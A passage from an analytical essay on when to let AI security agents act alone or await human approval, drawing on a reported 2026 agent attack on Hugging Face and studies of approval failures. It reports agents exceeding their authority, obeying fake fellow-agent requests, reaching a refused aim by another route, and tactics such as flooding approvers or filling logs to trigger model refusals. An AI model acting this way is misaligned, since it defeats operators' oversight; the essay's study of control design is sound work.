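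On the logistics network, the operator could justify giving the agent standing authority to block addresses from daily work alone, since the agent does it hundreds of times and people can check each block. For isolating a machine, the operator might ask for 300 different staged intrusions without a violation, run on the exact set-up the agent will use in service, with its supervisors out of reach. Many of the scenarios should be impossible to resolve by permitted means, and should include stray passwords left in files and requests from senders claiming to be fellow agents, because agents broke their instructions under these conditions in 2026. Wiping a machine would call for closer to 3,000 staged intrusions, which may not be worth the effort because wiping can usually wait until the morning. No number of staged runs would justify letting the agent disable servers abroad, because the exercises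 cannot reproduce other people's machines.

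## What waiting for a human costs, and what the human catches

Staged intrusions can give the logistics operator a rough idea of how often the agent will exceed its authority. The operator also has to estimate how much damage an attacker does while a request waits for a supervisor, and how many wrongful requests the supervisor refuses. Even a low rate of exceeding authority may be too high if waiting does almost no harm, and a fairly high rate may be acceptable if the supervisor would have approved the bad acts anyway.

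### How fast intrusions move

Feaver and Geers used speed on both sides of their argument. They said a cyber attack can do its damage before a commander reacts, but also that attackers move at human speed, in steps that defenders can stop. Both claims can be true if the first describes the final strike and the second describes the campaign leading up to it.

AI agents have changed intrusion campaigns, as the 2025 intrusion suggested. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 left a much more detailed record. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. The true rate was probably higher, because the count includes only the actions that investigators could recover. An Italian summary,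 noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, reports that much of the activity fell on a single day.

The attack still had stages. The agents first went through other organizations' systems to reach a point from which they could attack Hugging Face, then spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to a passage from its timeline reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the second stage. A malicious dataset ran code on a worker program, and the agents used it to gain control of the underlying machine, collect passwords and keys, and move into several internal clusters over a weekend. A defender could have stopped them at any of these steps. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the security monitoring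 service SANS Internet Storm Center, similarly describes the operator's speed and autonomy as new, "not the moves it makes", and recommends old remedies, such as credentials that expire quickly and grant little access.

Hugging Face did not use all the time those steps gave it. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* says that Hugging Face's defences blocked numerous attempts over several days and nobody reacted, because security teams often treat a blocked attempt as mere information. Kaspersky sells security software and has an interest in the lesson, but its account fits Hugging Face's remedy, which was to change its alerts so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

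If a supervisor there had needed ten minutes to approve cutting off an infected cluster, the delay would have equalled about 0.3 per cent of the two and a half days. Slow detection gave the agents far more time than a slow approval would have.

In another case from 2026, a supervisor would have had much less time to act. ZeroHunt, an anonymous security blog and therefore a weak source, describes an AI agent that broke into an organization on 10 May through a flaw in Marimo, a programming notebook. The intrusion lasted about an hour and used eleven internet addresses. The agent apparently read twelve stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in 22 seconds, which is too fast for a supervisor to approve a response. An automated defender might also have missed it, since no single step looked malicious. But the organization had 17 days' notice of the flaw, because on 23 April the American cybersecurity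 agency added it to its list of those attackers were exploiting and gave federal agencies until 7 May to fix it.

Feaver and Geers are still right that attacks take many steps, but the steps no longer happen at human speed, and most of the time available to defenders now comes before the alarm. The harm from a supervisor's delay depends on when the alarm sounds. A ten-minute delay will probably do little harm if the alarm sounds when an intruder first signs in to the logistics network with a stolen account, but if it sounds when the fuel server starts encrypting files, most of them may be lost in that time.

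Speed also affects which acts are worth delegating. Hugging Face's attackers worked from a swarm of short-lived test environments and ran their control channel through public services, moving it as they went. If an agent blocks one address, the attacker switches to another, and if it blocks the public service, it cuts off staff who use that service for work. Feaver and Geers gave a similar warning, that an attack may have taken a new form by the time leaders decide how to respond. Most people would happily let an agent block traffic alone, but that does the least against this kind of attacker. Isolating machines and cancelling passwords work better, but do more harm when the agent is wrong.

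Waiting does the least harm for act (d), disabling the attacker's server abroad. Governments have not rushed to retaliate. Feaver and Geers write that Iran may have waited two years to answer Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked its nuclear programme. After North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures, President Obama promised a response at a time and place of America's choosing. If an attacker changes machines every few minutes, an immediate counterstrike would probably hit one he had already left.

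### What delayed the defenders

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's responders first sent the attack logs to leading commercial AI models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters refused them because the filters could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They finished in hours a reconstruction that would usually take days, and the stolen passwords in the logs never left the company. Hugging Face's disclosure does not describe anybody waiting for permission to cut off the intruders.

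This resembles paralysis, although the responders had full authority over their own network. Only the AI companies could give the permission they lacked, so a second telephone line or a deputy on the night shift would not have helped. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost. The refusals probably delayed the investigation more than they prolonged the intrusion, but the team needed the analysis to learn which passwords the agents had touched, and until then it could not be sure it had cancelled them all.

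Some AI companies offer a form of advance authority for this situation. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models to special access programmes. A defender who joins one before an attack does not have to prove her good faith during it. Hugging Face recommends that defenders keep a capable model tested and ready on their own machines. This amounts to taking custody of the model, and it means they can still use it if their connection to the vendor fails. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and the providers do face a dilemma, since an attacker can also claim to be investigating an incident.

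Even with every credential on the network, the logistics agent can fail to isolate the fuel server if the vendor's filter stops it from reading the intruder's script. Its operators should therefore test the model on real attack code before relying on it.

The Coreflood takedown is a clearer example of defenders delayed by a missing approval. The government needed users' authorization to clean their machines. The delay had a good reason, because the computers belonged to other people. That reason would also apply to the logistics agent in act (d), but not in the other three acts.

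OpenAI was slower than Hugging Face to understand what its agents were doing. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI investigated internally and then asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials involved. Hugging Face had already done so, and OpenAI learned from the reply that its own agents were responsible for the attack. Nobody was approving the agents' actions one by one, so the case is not evidence about approval. It does show how late a supervisor can discover a problem when she reviews agents' actions only after the fact.

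### How many bad requests people stop

A supervisor who answers in time is useful only if she refuses some of the requests she should refuse. Her approval rate is weak evidence of this. If 95 per cent of an agent's requests are sound, a careful supervisor will approve about 95 per cent of them, and so will a careless one who approves at random at that rate. The relevant measure is the share of unsound requests she stops. Most recent research concerns people who use AI agents for coding and office work, where the reviewer is usually the person who set the task.

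*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. In one, people wrote rules beforehand for whether the agent should always go ahead, never go ahead, or ask, depending on the kind of consequence. The other two were baselines, one of which kept a human in the loop while the agent worked. The prewritten rules blocked less overreach than either baseline, but only the difference from the human-in-the-loop baseline remained significant after statistical correction.

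Under the standing rules, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. People had approved 133 of these when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. Most of the failures under this design therefore had a person's approval, but this does not mean that people approve 90 per cent of bad requests, because the 148 exclude every request that somebody refused. People using the standing rules saw fewer prompts about overreaching actions than the other groups did, and approved a larger share of them. For each of seven actions that the study compared, their approval rate was the highest of the three groups. Perhaps people who had already written a rule felt they had dealt with the risk.

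Of the 140 rules that people wrote in the study, only 26 settled a decision in advance, and the other 114 required the agent to ask. An operator who tries to write a delegative grant may therefore still leave the night shift with many questions to answer. Blanket rules were also a poor fit for three of the categories, which contained both actions that the task required and actions that went too far. For private data, however, a flat "never" would have blocked all the overreach and nothing that the task needed. On the logistics network, a flat ban would probably work for attacks on foreign servers but would work badly for isolating machines, since the agent may have to isolate a machine to stop an intruder.

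*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on people's files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on a setting that approves everything, often called "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the user approved a prompt that did not explain what would happen. The prompts show the command rather than its effect on the files. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

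People file such reports when something has gone wrong, so the study cannot show how often approval works. It is better evidence about why approval fails, and a duty officer's approval could fail for the same reasons. She learns almost nothing from a request to run a script called "restore_fuel.sh", and she may not have time to read the script.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, adds that someone who approves the same request repeatedly may be acting out of habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the work. Operators who widen an agent's authority after fifty approvals in a row often treat those approvals as a sign of trust. The study notes that some coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, let the user approve either one action or a whole class of actions for the session or longer. On the logistics network, the second option would let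 an officer who is tired of the prompts turn a release into standing authority with one click.

The study also describes how agents, by design, respond to a refusal by looking for another way to complete the task. This is useful if the user objected only to the method. If she objected to the aim, the agent may reach the same result by another route. Suppose an officer refuses to let the agent isolate the fuel server because the convoys need it, and the agent then blocks every address the server connects to, so the convoys lose the server anyway. An approval screen that lets the officer refuse the outcome as well as the command would help.

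People stop some bad requests. During the AI Security Institute's incident, for example, a software maintainer rejected an agent's code. He knew the software well and had no reason to hurry, so he was reviewing under close to ideal conditions.

How much better could a good screen make the reviewer? *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests this for actions that look harmless alone but complete a harmful sequence. Its 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, using one of four interfaces:

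- a conventional prompt;
- a prompt that also shows the details of the action;
- a prompt with those details, the relevant policy, and a log of earlier actions in order of time;
- a prompt with the same facts as the third, arranged to show how the earlier actions and the new one add up.

The third and fourth screens contain identical information, so a difference between them must come from the arrangement. An operator could sensibly copy this design, because the logistics agent that cuts off a depot one address at a time creates the same problem for its supervisor. But the operator should use more than 240 decisions per interface. With 240, a difference of less than about nine percentage points would be hard to tell from chance, even if all the decisions were independent. Volunteers who make 12 decisions each also get less tired than an officer who makes hundreds in a month.

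In September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified at a congressional hearing on military AI and human rights (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). She said that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control, and that one person may be supervising several systems (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Her testimony included no measurements, but the studies of office and coding agents are consistent with it. To demonstrate control, an army would have to show how many wrongful requests its officers refuse, and under what workload.

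The logistics operator can measure the share of wrongful requests its officers stop by mixing fake ones with the ordinary requests and having the approval service discard the fakes whatever the officer decides. If officers stop 50 out of 100 fakes, the true share probably lies between 40 and 60 per cent. The fakes need to be as persuasive as the requests a deceived agent would write, or the test will overstate the share officers stop.

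### Weighing a grant against a release

An operator can combine these estimates in a simple calculation. For each alarm, let

- *p* be the chance that the attack is real;
- *h* be the chance that a human decides in time;
- *L* be the loss if nobody does;
- *e* be the chance that the agent's act is wrongful, whether unauthorized or mistaken;
- *U* be the harm a wrongful act does;
- *c* be the share of wrongful acts that a human stops.

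If the agent has standing authority, nothing is lost by waiting, and wrongful acts do an average of *eU* in harm. If the agent needs a release, waiting loses *p*(1 − *h*)*L* on average, and the wrongful acts that get past the human do (1 − *c*)*eU*. Granting authority is better when

*eU* < *p*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *c*)*eU*,

which simplifies to

*p*(1 − *h*)*L* > *ceU*.

The left side is the average loss from waiting, and the right side is the average harm that the human would have prevented. If the human stops nothing, *c* is zero and asking her has no benefit, however unreliable the agent is.

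Suppose one alarm in five is real, a human decides too late half the time, and a late decision costs $1 million. Suppose also that one act in a hundred is wrongful and the human stops half of those. The left side is then 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $100,000. If a wrongful act does $10 million of harm, the right side is 0.5 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $50,000, and the operator should grant the authority. If it does $100 million of harm, the right side is $500,000, and the operator should require a release. The two sides are equal when a wrongful act does $20 million of harm.

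The same agent could be on either side of that line, depending on its credential. A wrongful act might do $10 million of harm if the agent can only isolate a few machines, and $100 million if it has an administrator's password. An operator can therefore make a grant worthwhile by reducing what the credential allows, even if the agent becomes no more reliable.

The result is sensitive to the other figures too. Each row below changes one thing in the $10 million example.

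| Change | Loss from waiting | Harm the human prevents | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $100,000 | $50,000 | Grant |
| A human decides in time nine times out of ten | $20,000 | $50,000 | Release |
| The human stops only one wrongful act in ten | $100,000 | $10,000 | Grant |
| Acting at once saves only 40% of the loss | $40,000 | $50,000 | Release |
| Unanswered requests also stop wrongful acts | $100,000 | $75,000 | Grant |
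| Each response to a false alarm costs $200,000 | $100,000 | $130,000 | Release |

The last three rows correct for things the formula leaves out. The formula assumes that the agent's act prevents the whole loss, which is optimistic. At Hugging Face, isolating one machine would not have removed attackers who already had passwords for several clusters. The formula also does not account for unanswered requests, which lapse and so cannot do harm. With half of all requests unanswered and the human stopping half of the rest, three quarters of the wrongful acts never happen.

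False alarms are the most important of the three. If only one alarm in five is real, an agent that isolates a machine at every alarm will be wrong four times out of five. So *e* can be 1 per cent only if the agent recognizes nearly all the false alarms or if isolating a healthy machine does too little harm to count. The last row includes that harm, half of which the human would have prevented.

Two of the inputs, *h* and *U*, are easy to misestimate. The operator needs the value of *h* during real attacks, not on ordinary days. If a supervisor answers nine requests out of ten on ordinary days but only two out of ten during attacks, the loss from waiting is $160,000, but using the ordinary figure gives $20,000. In the $10 million example, that mistake changes the answer from a grant to a release. *U* has to be an average that includes rare disasters. Suppose 99 wrongful acts in 100 do $1 million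 of harm and the other does $5 billion. The typical harm would favor a grant, but the average is about $51 million, which clearly calls for a release.

The calculation also compares only two options, and sometimes both are bad. In the $100 million example, an agent with standing authority on average prevents $200,000 of losses and does $1 million of harm per alarm. An agent that needs a release prevents $100,000 and does $500,000 of harm, or $250,000 if unanswered requests count as stopped. Requiring a release is better than granting standing authority, but the operator would do better still to deny the agent this power and have a human wipe the server with her own password. An approval screen can make operators think a power is safe to give an agent that should not have it.

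Some things do not fit the formula. It treats *L* as all or nothing, though losses usually grow minute by minute. A military operator may be weighing lives or the outcome of a battle against a breach of law, with no agreed value for either. And a commander may want a named officer to make the decision, even if her approval catches few errors, because somebody has to be accountable for it.

### How an enemy can exploit each posture

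The calculation treats *p*, *h*, *e* and *c* as facts about the world, but an enemy can change all of them.

An enemy can exploit the assertive posture by making sure that no one answers. The simplest way is to cut the link, but he can also attack when nobody is watching. Hugging Face's attackers spread through its clusters over a weekend. Nothing suggests that they chose the weekend, but a human enemy would choose one. If he attacks while the only supervisor is asleep or on a plane, *h* falls to nearly zero even though he has broken nothing.

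An intruder can also flood the approvers with requests. Suppose the officer on the logistics network needs two minutes to judge a request properly, so she can handle 30 an hour. If the intruder sets off 120 alarms an hour, she can either keep judging each request properly and reach only one in four, which reduces *h*, or spend 30 seconds on each and answer them all, which reduces *c*. She may also start approving whole classes of actions, as coding agents let their users do.

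Hugging Face's defenders faced a similar problem, although with alerts rather than approval requests. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's statement that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise" of thousands of failed ones. The agents kept trying whatever might work and did not intend to distract anyone. But an enemy can run the same kind of agent specifically to distract defenders, at little expense.

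Flooding also hurts a delegative agent. If only one of the 120 alarms is real, an agent that responds to all of them and acts wrongfully once in a hundred times will commit about 1.2 wrongful acts an hour. In the $10 million example, the chance that any one alarm is real has fallen from one in five to less than one in a hundred. Even if the officer reaches only a quarter of the requests, waiting loses an average of about $6,000 per alarm, while a human would prevent $50,000 of harm. The calculation therefore now favours requiring a release, even though releases are hardest to get during a flood. The operator's best protection is to filter the alarms before either the agent or the officer sees them, for example by passing on only those that a second, separate monitor confirms.

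An enemy who can make healthy machines look infected can turn a delegative agent against its owner, as he can with a conditional one. The limits that make delegation safer can also help him. Suppose the agent may isolate three machines an hour. He fakes an infection on three unimportant computers at one minute past the hour, waits for the agent to isolate them, and then starts encrypting the fuel server, which the agent has no allowance left to isolate. The operator can reserve part of the allowance for the most important machines, or let the agent ask for a release once the allowance runs out.

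Under conditional control, flooding a supervisor with requests can give an enemy an easy way to forge one of the conditions. If the agent gains authority when no supervisor has answered for ten minutes, an officer who is buried in requests looks the same to the approval service as one who has lost her connection. The enemy can leave the chat service running, flood it, and let the agent's requests lapse. The approval service could guard against this by checking whether the officer has answered anything in the past ten minutes. If she has, it should move the agent's request to the front of her queue and keep the agent waiting.

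An intruder could also exploit the kind of safety filters that held up Hugging Face's investigators, and this would work under any posture. Nobody planted the attack commands in those logs to make the commercial models refuse, but an intruder on the logistics network could fill the fuel server's logs with exploit code so that the defending agent's model refuses to process them. The agent would still have its credentials, its authority and a supervisor ready to approve its actions, but it could no longer monitor what was happening on the server.
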